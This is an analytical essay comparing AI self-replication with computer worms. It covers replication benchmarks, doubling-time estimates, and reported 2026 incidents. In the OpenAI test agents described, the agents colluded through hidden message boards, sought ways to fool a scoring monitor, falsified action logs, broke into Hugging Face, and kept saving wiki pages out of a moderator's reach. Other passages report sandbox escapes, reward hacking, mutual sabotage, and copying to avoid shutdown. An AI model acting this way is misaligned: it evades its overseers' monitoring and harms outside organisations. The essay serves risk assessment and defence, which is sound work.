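A simple worm with an AI-written exploit could spread as fast as WannaCry did, because the AI would have finished its work before the worm was released. A worm that uses AI as it spreads must also, on each machine, copy a model or reach one it can use, get everything running, and then reason about the next target. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often AI systems complete these steps and roughly how long they take, but only on test machines.

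### Early tests of the separate steps

In March 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves to another machine. They had given the systems access to that machine in advance, so the result doesn't show that any of them could break in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the systems, which used Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, succeeded in 70% of attempts. A fairly small model could therefore install a working copy of itself once it had access.

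RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025, divides replication into four parts. An agent has to obtain resources such as computing power, steal a model's weights, install them on new hardware and stay there for a long time. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts meets it.

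Black and colleagues at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that AI models were good at tasks such as using the websites of companies that rent out computers, but struggled to copy themselves onto those computers and keep their access. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. They also cautioned that a model able to do every task separately might still fail to combine them.

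### Breaking in and installing a copy

Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. In each test, an agent on one machine had to take control of a web server on another and install a working copy of a model there, along with a harness. The agent had to find the server's flaw itself, but Palisade had made this easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could read them. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

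| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Got a copy working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had more trouble installing a working copy than breaking in. GPT-5 took control of the server in 45 of 47 runs but never got a copy working, usually because it failed while moving the weights or starting the software that runs them. Slammer avoided this problem because it had nothing to install. Much of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, was in installation.

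The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a Qwen model with 122 billion weights. Air and colleagues used these results to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights as often as GPT-5.4 copied another model's.

The table leaves out runs where the model refused the task. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to 72% for Opus 4.6, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 15% for GPT-5.4. But refusals would offer little protection against a worm built on an open-weight model, because its builder could train the model to stop refusing.

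A worm's copies must also make more copies. To test this, Air and colleagues rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first one. The agent broke into the second server, copied its weights, harness and prompt there and started the new copy, which did the same to the third. The agents used a different flaw each time and reached the fourth server 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start, without human help. Air and colleagues then ended the experiment.

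That is about 54 minutes for each new copy. The chain shows that this can happen, but the run may have been lucky. If each step had a one in three chance of success, as in the two-machine tests, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. The agents also never had to look for a target. Each server had a directory entry that pointed to the next one, so the same prompt worked every time.

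### A week on a simulated company network

Guan and colleagues made their prototype worm do more of the searching. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent in any run had seven generations.

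The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this is probably wrong, because 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities. The 61.8% figure for machines that received a copy is correct.

The prototype ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. Guan and colleagues describe such models as poor at hacking on their own. They repeat failed attacks, lose passwords they found earlier and lose track of which machine they are connected to. The harness made up for much of this. It kept a record of discoveries, supplied technical facts the model lacked, and prompted the model several times for each decision, using different instructions, then combined the answers.

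This method makes a weak model more reliable, but it takes time because the prototype has to query its model repeatedly before each step.

However, the prototype could exploit flaws that nobody had programmed it to use. While running, it read published security advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. An ordinary worm's creator would have had to write a new exploit for each vulnerability and find a way to send it to the worm's copies.

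The average results imply slow growth. Spreading from one machine to about 21 in seven days takes 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours. The worm probably spread faster than that early on. Five doublings would have filled the network of 33 machines, so the worm may have spent some of the week on the last few difficult targets.

### Cheap home devices

The experiments behind Anthropic's October 2026 warning used much weaker hardware. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a worm could run on household devices instead of data-centre chips. They expected such a worm to take days to double in number.

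Part of the reason is that these devices run models slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion weights among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, a 1,000-token step takes 43 minutes. An agent that needs 100 such steps to infect another group of boxes would take about three days, even if it made no mistakes.

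The researchers set up the boxes by hand, so this test showed only that the hardware could run the model. To test replication, they used eight Android devices emulated in software on cloud servers. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, had to spread a model with eight billion weights from one device to the next. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. As in the tests with Claude, the model copied a different model rather than itself.

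Smaller models could not yet complete the whole sequence, but they did better with notes from earlier attempts. When a small model got stuck while setting up a device, the researchers started a new copy and gave it the old one's record of errors and attempted fixes. 量子位 reports that the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, apparently because the small model could not form useful questions.

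This is the kind of pooled learning that Bengio expected of AI systems with many copies. It suggests that an AI worm, unlike an ordinary one, might speed up as it spread, at least on devices it had encountered before.

However, even a very large number of household devices provides little computing power. 量子位 cites Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them TV boxes and cheap routers. In groups of 15, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article estimates their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, equivalent to about 40 H100 chips, although at 0.39 tokens a second per group the total would be only 52,000. By METR's measure, a large population of rogue agents would need the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Two million hijacked TV boxes could still flood a website with traffic, but they would provide much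 less computing power for AI than a modest data centre.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. In the first week of December it was too early to judge the forecast. Palisade's results make it plausible, since Qwen3.6-27B broke into a server and installed a working copy of itself in May. But the model did so on machines with powerful chips and ample memory, where a copy is much easier to set up than on an unfamiliar TV box. Zhou and Freeman treated a working household worm as a further step that might become possible soon after small models matched GLM-5.2.

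### Sizes and growth rates

Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, more than 140 million times the size of Slammer, which was 376 bytes. If copying time depended only on size, an AI worm would be far too slow to match Slammer.

Between data centres, though, moving the weights need not take most of the time. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 54 gigabytes in just over seven minutes. The average copy in Palisade's chain took 54 minutes, so at that speed the agents would have spent most of their time finding a way in, installing software and starting the model. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need six hours for the same transfer. In some of Palisade's runs, without any suggestion from Air and colleagues, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of sending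 them.

The time per copy gives a doubling time only if every copy keeps attacking new machines. In Palisade's chain, each agent made one copy and stopped, so the number of machines grew by one at a time. Suppose instead that each copy makes one attempt every T minutes and succeeds with probability p. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + p in each period, and the doubling time is

T × ln 2 / ln(1 + p).

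If every attempt succeeds, the number of copies doubles every 54 minutes. If one in three succeeds and failures take as long as successes, doubling takes 2.4 times as long, or about 2.2 hours. The next table shows how long one copy would take to become 75,000 at each rate, which requires about 16 doublings. Slammer infected roughly that many machines.

| Replicator | Data copied to each machine | Doubling time | Time for 16 doublings |
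|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes | 8.5 seconds | A little over 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if every attempt succeeds | 54 gigabytes | 54 minutes | 14 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, if one attempt in three succeeds | 54 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | A day and a half |
| Prototype by Guan and colleagues | The harness, plus a model if the machine has a suitable chip | 38 hours on average | 25 days |
| Household worm described by Zhou and Freeman | Several gigabytes | Days (3 assumed here) | 48 days |

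Only Slammer's doubling time comes from a real outbreak, and Slammer spread at that rate only briefly. The rows for AI are extrapolated from results on a handful of machines, on the assumption that they would hold for tens of thousands.

Slammer is also an extreme case. Qwen3.6-27B's best-case doubling time is slightly shorter than WannaCry's 1.2 hours. Sixteen doublings at WannaCry's rate would take 19 hours. WannaCry infected three times as many computers in about seven hours, so it either started on many machines or spread faster than that for part of the time. But WannaCry had to find its victims, while Palisade's agents already had the locations of theirs.

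### Objections to the test conditions

The most serious problem with extrapolating is that there may be few suitable victims. A machine needs a powerful GPU with enough memory to hold a complete copy of Qwen3.6-27B. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the public internet have one. They think finding the ones that are reachable and easy to break into would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they did not test whether an agent could find them.

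Suppose an AI worm can reach a million machines, one in a hundred of them has a suitable chip, and the worm can break into a fifth of those. It can then put complete copies on only 2,000 machines, so its growth stops after eleven doublings, well short of 75,000 machines, however fast it copies itself.

One way round this limit is for models to get smaller. Air and colleagues point out that good consumer graphics cards can run both of the smaller Qwen models that succeeded. Another way is for the worm to copy only its harness to ordinary machines, as the Toronto prototype did, but then many copies have to share one model. If that model can plan ten attacks an hour, a thousand machines that depend on it can launch only ten an hour between them.

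Critics also object that the machines in these tests were too easy to break into. Palisade's servers had no firewall or intrusion detection, and real web applications rarely store login details where Palisade put them. The Toronto researchers planted common weaknesses throughout their network. In Anthropic's replication test, the devices let anyone connect without a password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) says in its summary that the researchers had removed some security steps. *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026) calls the finding "necessarily tempered" by the difficulties the experiment revealed.

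The researchers largely agree. Zhou and Freeman called their results an upper bound and, as quoted by Saxton, wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Air and colleagues answer that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI's ability to break into systems is improving anyway. This is a fair defence of the experiment, because GPT-5's failures show that copying is itself hard. But it also means that we can't use the 81% for Opus 4.6 to estimate how often an agent would succeed against a well-run company. Failed attempts against better-protected targets would also lengthen the doubling time. With a success rate of 1% instead of 33%, the number of Qwen3.6-27B copies would take about two and a half days to double.

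The objection is weaker for household devices. Many owners of cheap TV boxes never change the default password, and the manufacturers rarely provide updates. Kimwolf infected two million devices without any AI. Anthropic's simplified test is therefore more realistic than it sounds, but Kimwolf's success also raises the question of what a criminal would gain by adding a model that takes days to copy. It gives some support to Bonifacic's remark that the threat is less novel than it seems. Zhou and Freeman answer that an AI worm would not be limited to the brands its author had studied.

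Models that fit on a single cheap device also make elementary mistakes. Saxton put one with a billion weights on the small computer that controls some of his lights, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One evening's trial is weak evidence, and a model with nine billion weights did far better in Anthropic's tests. But a worm has to complete a long series of steps correctly. A worm that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes all 20 only 36% of the time.

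A spreading AI's network traffic could also expose it. A single Slammer packet was small enough to pass unnoticed, though the flood of packets was obvious. A TV box that suddenly sends several gigabytes to its neighbours looks odd immediately, and Zhou and Freeman suggest that network operators watch for this. Palisade's 119-gigabyte transfers might stand out too, but Air and colleagues point out that their agents moved the files in several different ways, that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder.

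That median comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general. Probably few of those intruders had to move a hundred gigabytes and keep an expensive chip busy, as an AI would, so the chip's owner would probably notice an AI sooner. But a worm that doubled every 2.2 hours would reach 75,000 copies in a day and a half if there were enough machines, so defenders would have to be much quicker than the median to stop it early.

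クラウド Watch observes that doubts arise each time a company issues such a warning. Anthropic sells AI, and its warnings draw attention to its products. But Palisade and the Toronto researchers reached broadly similar conclusions with different models and methods, so even without Anthropic's study there is good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves through a series of machines. The evidence still lacks a test against ordinary computers with ordinary defences, which nobody could run on the open internet without releasing a worm.

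### What intelligence costs and what it gains

A worm spreads more slowly if it has to reason about every machine. Each copy of Slammer, scanning at random, found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in one attempt out of three, far more often than a random scan does, but each attempt took most of an hour. At that pace it would gain a new victim every 2.7 hours, nearly 700 times more slowly than Slammer, even if someone told it where to find the next victim.

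Faster chips and better models will reduce the difference in speed, but an agent that needs five minutes per machine and always succeeds would still take about 20 times as long as Slammer to infect each victim. So an AI worm that runs a model at every step is unlikely to match the fastest simple worms, though it may match slower ones such as WannaCry.

An AI worm does not have to consult a model at every step, though. Suppose an agent spends a day working out how to enter one brand of TV box. It can write the method as a short program and pass it to all its copies, which can then infect every other box of that brand without consulting a model. The worm would spread through those boxes as fast as a simple worm. When the boxes run out, the agent can start work on another brand. The experiments with inherited notes are a small step in this direction, but they concerned how to set up a model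 after a break-in. None of the three teams reported a worm that switched between reasoning and fast copying.

An AI worm spreads more slowly than a simple one, but it can infect a wider range of machines. The Toronto prototype could read about new flaws and try different methods on different machines, so the number it could infect could grow while it was running. If nobody stops it first, a slow worm that gets into 60% of a company's computers by the end of the week will do more harm there than a simple worm that can get into only 2% in a minute.

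A worm that spreads slowly gives people more time to respond than the ten minutes they had with Slammer. If Zhou and Freeman are right about household devices, a worm on TV boxes would take several weeks to reach as many machines as Slammer did. In that time, internet providers could see gigabytes leaving boxes that normally only receive films, but the worm could also try to exploit flaws that were unknown when it started.

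## Whether AI agents get out of control without being built to spread

In the replication tests, researchers told the agents to copy themselves or built them to do it. Such tests measure whether a system can do something when it tries (capability), not whether it tries without being asked (propensity).

The distinction between being able to spread and trying to spread hardly matters for a worm, because its author programmed it to always try. An agent may be able to break into a server and never attempt it. If agents attempt something forbidden in a fraction p of their runs, and succeed in a fraction q of those attempts, then n runs produce about n × p × q successes. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, one in a thousand tries to get out of its test environment, and one in ten of those succeeds. About three agents would get out, but someone who had watched a hundred of them would probably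 have seen nothing wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, without being told to. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. After six days at the company's offices, three outside investigators gave their own account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

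In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known vulnerability in a program to reach hidden data. Under its instructions, the agent would fail if it got the data any other way. From 7 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to separate it from the internet and the other agents. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

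Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. Late on 8 July one of them posted a request for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would review the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them then spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had never put in place. They could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

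The search led some agents to Hugging Face, hoping to learn more about how the test was scored. On 10 July an agent found and shared working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on them. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. About 700 eventually took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

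At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents might be responsible.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took private user data and hijacked a computing environment rented by another organisation. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers.

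Cyber Daily reported that before anyone knew where the attack had come from, Hugging Face said it matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting. To the victim, an agent acting against its operator's wishes looked much like one sent by a criminal.

### What the agents were after

Language models write out reasoning before they act, and the investigators read this text to infer the agents' motives. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many had already concluded that their task had no solution to steal. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 seemed to mainly want information about the scoring, and about 30 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts.

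Those numbers are uncertain. The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents sort them, and they had no time to check the sorting carefully. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential material from the report. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, said that groups like METR depend for access on the companies they investigate (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

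The evidence that the agents were exceeding their instructions is stronger, because many of them wrote that they were. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Of the roughly 1,300 agents whose records the investigators had, between three and six considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

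### How far error, speed and numbers explain it

Someone who sees AI agents as a kind of malware could explain all this without mentioning goals. They could say that OpenAI made a mistake in its test, ran many copies of one program at machine speed, and caused the same kind of mess that Morris did in 1988.

Part of the story fits the comparison with worms very well. On 4 July, before the break-in, agents in an earlier round of tests sent so much traffic to the store of software packages that it stopped working. This could happen without any agent intending it, just as Slammer's copies could bring down networks without having that goal.

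The impossible tasks also mattered a great deal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators think even more tasks are impossible, perhaps 30% to 40%.

The large number of agents could explain how the message board started. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever think of leaving a note for the others, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents does so is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. But the number of agents can't explain why, once agents had found the board, they commonly used it and joined the attack.

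Only agents that OpenAI had already started joined the board, though its early growth looked a little like an outbreak. Fifty-three agents had posted within three hours of the first message, with the number doubling about every half hour. Growth then slowed, and it took another three hours to reach 76. More agents joined on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more. The agents themselves kept running on OpenAI's computers and put only a small control program on Hugging Face's.

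The agents passed know-how to one another. An agent would publish a working method, others would test it and some would improve it. One method let an agent make the record show a different command from the one it had run. At least 96 agents used it, though only in small, obvious trials as far as the investigators could tell. Know-how could also outlast the agents that produced it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store.

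The malware account is weakest at explaining how the agents reacted to obstacles. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July and blocked the access behind it. Two days later, agents were leaving messages by another route. A worm would have kept sending the request that no longer worked. The agents also showed goal-directed behaviour when they divided up the work, dropped projects that were getting nowhere and moved to more promising ones.

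Their goal, though, was only to pass a test. They collected passwords and access along the way, much as the thesis of instrumental convergence would predict, but they were surprisingly careless about their own survival. Agents nearing the end of their budget agreed to experiments that might end their run, because the results would help the others. Other agents pressed one with a very large budget left to do the same, and it wrote, "Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its own chance of passing.

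I think both accounts are needed. OpenAI's mistakes and the number of agents made trouble likely to start somewhere, and it ended up inside another company's servers because the agents were pursuing a passing score.

### DseWiki

Seven weeks before that, other OpenAI agents had started to make much the same use of DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming that anyone could edit. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September 2026 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, had found the agents' posts while searching the web for traces of AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

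The agents' posts fit a routine lookup task, although Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the exercise as probably a test of hacking. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, the agents had to look up statistics about a shuffled list of states or countries, with fifteen minutes for the first question and sixty seconds for each later one. They could read the web but were not supposed to write to it. Many agents worked through the same list at different speeds, so a fast one could leave answers for the slower ones. One posted a figure for Nevada, and when another agent got the Nevada question twenty minutes later, it answered at once.

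Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, or one every 47 seconds, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Nolan puts the total at more than 15,000. A human moderator had begun deleting the pages. On 19 June, agents noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ. The edits stopped three days later. Visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI had come to the site shortly before, so the researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

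Answers spread from agent to agent, as did tips on cheating and on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Agents also copied whole pages to save them from the moderator. But this was not a prompt worm, because an agent that read the figure for Nevada could use it and leave without passing anything on. Agents also didn't have to copy themselves, because OpenAI kept supplying new ones.

It is still unclear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may explain it. If agents that happened to use the wiki got better scores, training would have strengthened the habit, and later agents would have started out knowing where to look. If he is right, every new agent running on the model would have inherited the behaviour through its weights, which is not how any worm spreads. OpenAI has not confirmed the idea, but its report on Hugging Face describes something similar.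 The agents that set up the message board in July ran on a model that had been in training while an earlier board existed.

The edits are a good test of the malware account because they did so little harm and needed so little skill. There were so many posts because the agents were numerous and fast, and answers were worth sharing because the time limit was hard to meet. The backup copies are harder to explain this way, because making them required some understanding of what the moderator was doing and would do next.

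More cases may come to light. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and nobody knows which company ran most of the agents.

### Other evidence on propensity

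Other developers have had similar trouble, which suggests that the two incidents may not just reflect one company's habits. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined the danger of rogue deployments, which are agents that run inside an AI company without its permission, and documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies. When Google DeepMind set a swarm of agents to work on mathematics problems, some of the agents began to cheat (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

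Incidents of cheating show that agents break rules they have been given, most often when a task is hard. But cheating on a task is very different from setting up a hidden deployment, and most of these incidents don't show an agent trying to stay beyond its developer's reach. Some of the cheating was accidental, since developers write faulty tests and a program can stumble on the fault. Accident explains fewer of the cases in which agents hid what they had done.

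Agents don't always help each other, either. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which Claude agents sabotaged one another over shared work. Together with the self-sacrifice on OpenAI's message board, this suggests that how agents treat each other depends heavily on their training and the situation. It also distinguishes them from worms, whose copies can get in each other's way, as the Morris worm's did, but can't do so deliberately.

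None of these cases involved an agent copying itself, the behaviour that defines a worm. Earlier studies of that behaviour had mostly told agents to replicate. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 21 different models realistic jobs in which they could copy themselves, such as keeping a service running as demand rose and fell. They also added pressures such as the threat of being shut down. They measured how often the agents made too many copies, and how many extra. Over half of the agents scored above the researchers' threshold for risk.

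An agent that has permission to start copies of itself, and starts too many while trying to cope with a busy period, has made the same kind of mistake as Morris. The malware account fully covers that case. But an agent that copies itself because someone is about to shut it down is much closer to what people who worry about goal-directed AI expect. A single risk score can't separate the two. The researchers also designed the situations to bring out a conflict between the agent's aims and the user's, so the share of agents that failed doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

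### Whether these were just badly contained tests

Many security specialists think the Hugging Face break-in reveals more about OpenAI than about AI. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* says security chiefs should be on alert, though "not for the reasons OpenAI suggests". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to weak monitoring and missed warnings.

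According to OpenAI's own timeline, agents were leaving each other notes by the middle of May, and a team at the company saw some of the notes, along with forbidden internet access, later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the tests, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop them. After the outage of 4 July, the people in charge of the response did not understand what the message board meant, and the tests restarted three days later.

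On this view, OpenAI took a model it had trained never to give up, removed its safeguards, gave it impossible hacking tasks and left gaps in its containment. An expert quoted by Scientific American said that the model "wasn't malicious; it was just doing what it was optimized to do".

Experiments also support this. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions that customers get. A model's propensity to attack therefore depends heavily on its setting, even when its capability stays the same. A reduction of that size would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven, too few to share out the work as hundreds did. But customers may run more than a hundred times as many agents as OpenAI did in these tests, so the total number of attackers might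 not be lower.

The sceptics are right that the containment was poor, but I don't think that makes the incident uninformative about AI. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. The same weaknesses would not have mattered with software that stopped when its task proved impossible.

OpenAI traced part of the reason to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time that way. It got a reward for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. This sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. It was an unintended result of how OpenAI trained the model. Other companies also reward their models for finished tasks.

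The DseWiki agents also pose a problem for the sceptics. They were looking up statistics and had permission to use the web. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the posts showed agents being "even more persistent and clever" in colluding than people had known.

Poor containment is normal, and wherever large numbers of agents run, some will have it. The Slammer worm infected only machines whose owners had neglected a patch, yet people still consider worms dangerous.

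Saying that an agent was "just doing what it was optimized to do" can also sound more comforting than it is. The fear about goal-directed AI is that it could cause harm, even without malice, by pursuing a goal its makers taught it by accident, and the agents in July had such a goal.

### The harm so far

The harm has been tiny compared with the harm from worms. WannaCry and NotPetya each infected hundreds of thousands of computers, while OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's systems. In the wiki case, a moderator lost some time.

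The Morris worm, which mostly took up staff time, is a closer match. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in alone used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The total cost also includes the work at both companies, the rebuild of some of OpenAI's research systems and the shutdown of the model. It was probably in the millions of dollars, which would still be less than a hundredth of the rough estimate for WannaCry.

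However, the damage was small partly because the agents had no use for more. They had enough access to change or delete parts of Hugging Face's systems. One of them noticed that it could restart or delete machines that were in use and decided not to on ethical grounds, but continued with the rest of the attack. Morris's worm could have erased files only if somebody had changed its code, whereas the agents might have done so if they had thought it would help them pass the test.

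The agents were also fairly easy to stop once somebody knew about them, because they depended on OpenAI's computers and the company could switch them off. That puts the episode nearer to a "deviation" than to a "bounded" loss of control on Apollo Research's scale. But OpenAI took nine days after the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers to connect the attack with its own agents, and did so only after Hugging Face had detected, ended and announced the intrusion.

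## Whether the defences against malware work on AI

Defenders can patch the flaw a worm uses, separate networks so that it cannot spread between them, watch for unusual traffic, seize the servers that control it, and pursue its source. They tried most of these on the Conficker worm, which they contained but never eliminated.

### How defenders contained Conficker

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. A later version also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB sticks, so it could infect patched computers.

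Conficker's creators controlled the worm through web addresses. Every day each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of 250 addresses and visited them to look for new instructions. The creators needed to register only one of them to send instructions. But researchers worked out the formula, which let them calculate future lists and register the addresses first. In February 2009 Microsoft, several security companies and organisations that run the internet's naming system announced a joint effort to do this, which became the Conficker Working Group.

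The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than a hundred national domains. Each computer tried 500 of them. If the creators had controlled one address for a day, about 1% of the computers running that version would have visited it. The group therefore had to persuade registries around the world to block nearly all of the addresses every day.

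The blocking did not work completely. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and in April 2009 the worm's creators used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them. They never used the worm for anything much larger. A later review, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the group's biggest success was keeping the creators from controlling the network, and that its biggest failure was that it could not clean up the infected computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years, although its creators had abandoned it.

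### Patching

If enough owners install a patch against an ordinary worm, it runs out of machines to infect. But a patch closes only one of the ways an AI worm can get in. Still, the prototype that Guan and colleagues built in Toronto used no zero-day vulnerabilities. It relied on reused passwords, careless settings and published flaws that nobody had patched. Owners can fix all of these, so routine security work would still help a great deal.

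Speed is a harder problem. Guan and colleagues say their prototype can start using a newly published vulnerability within hours. The credit rating agency Moody's found that it typically takes three months to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, according to an October 2026 report in Infosecurity Magazine.

Defenders also have far more vulnerabilities to patch than they used to. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 published in 2026 by 9 November, or about 300 a day. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) puts the total at more than 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them. That share has stayed steady, so if the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. The share might also rise if AI made exploits easy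 to write.

VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI, which finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives security researchers and companies access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Leaving out duplicates and withdrawn findings, he found that on 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, another 4,866 as reported to the people who maintain the software, and 193 as not yet reported.

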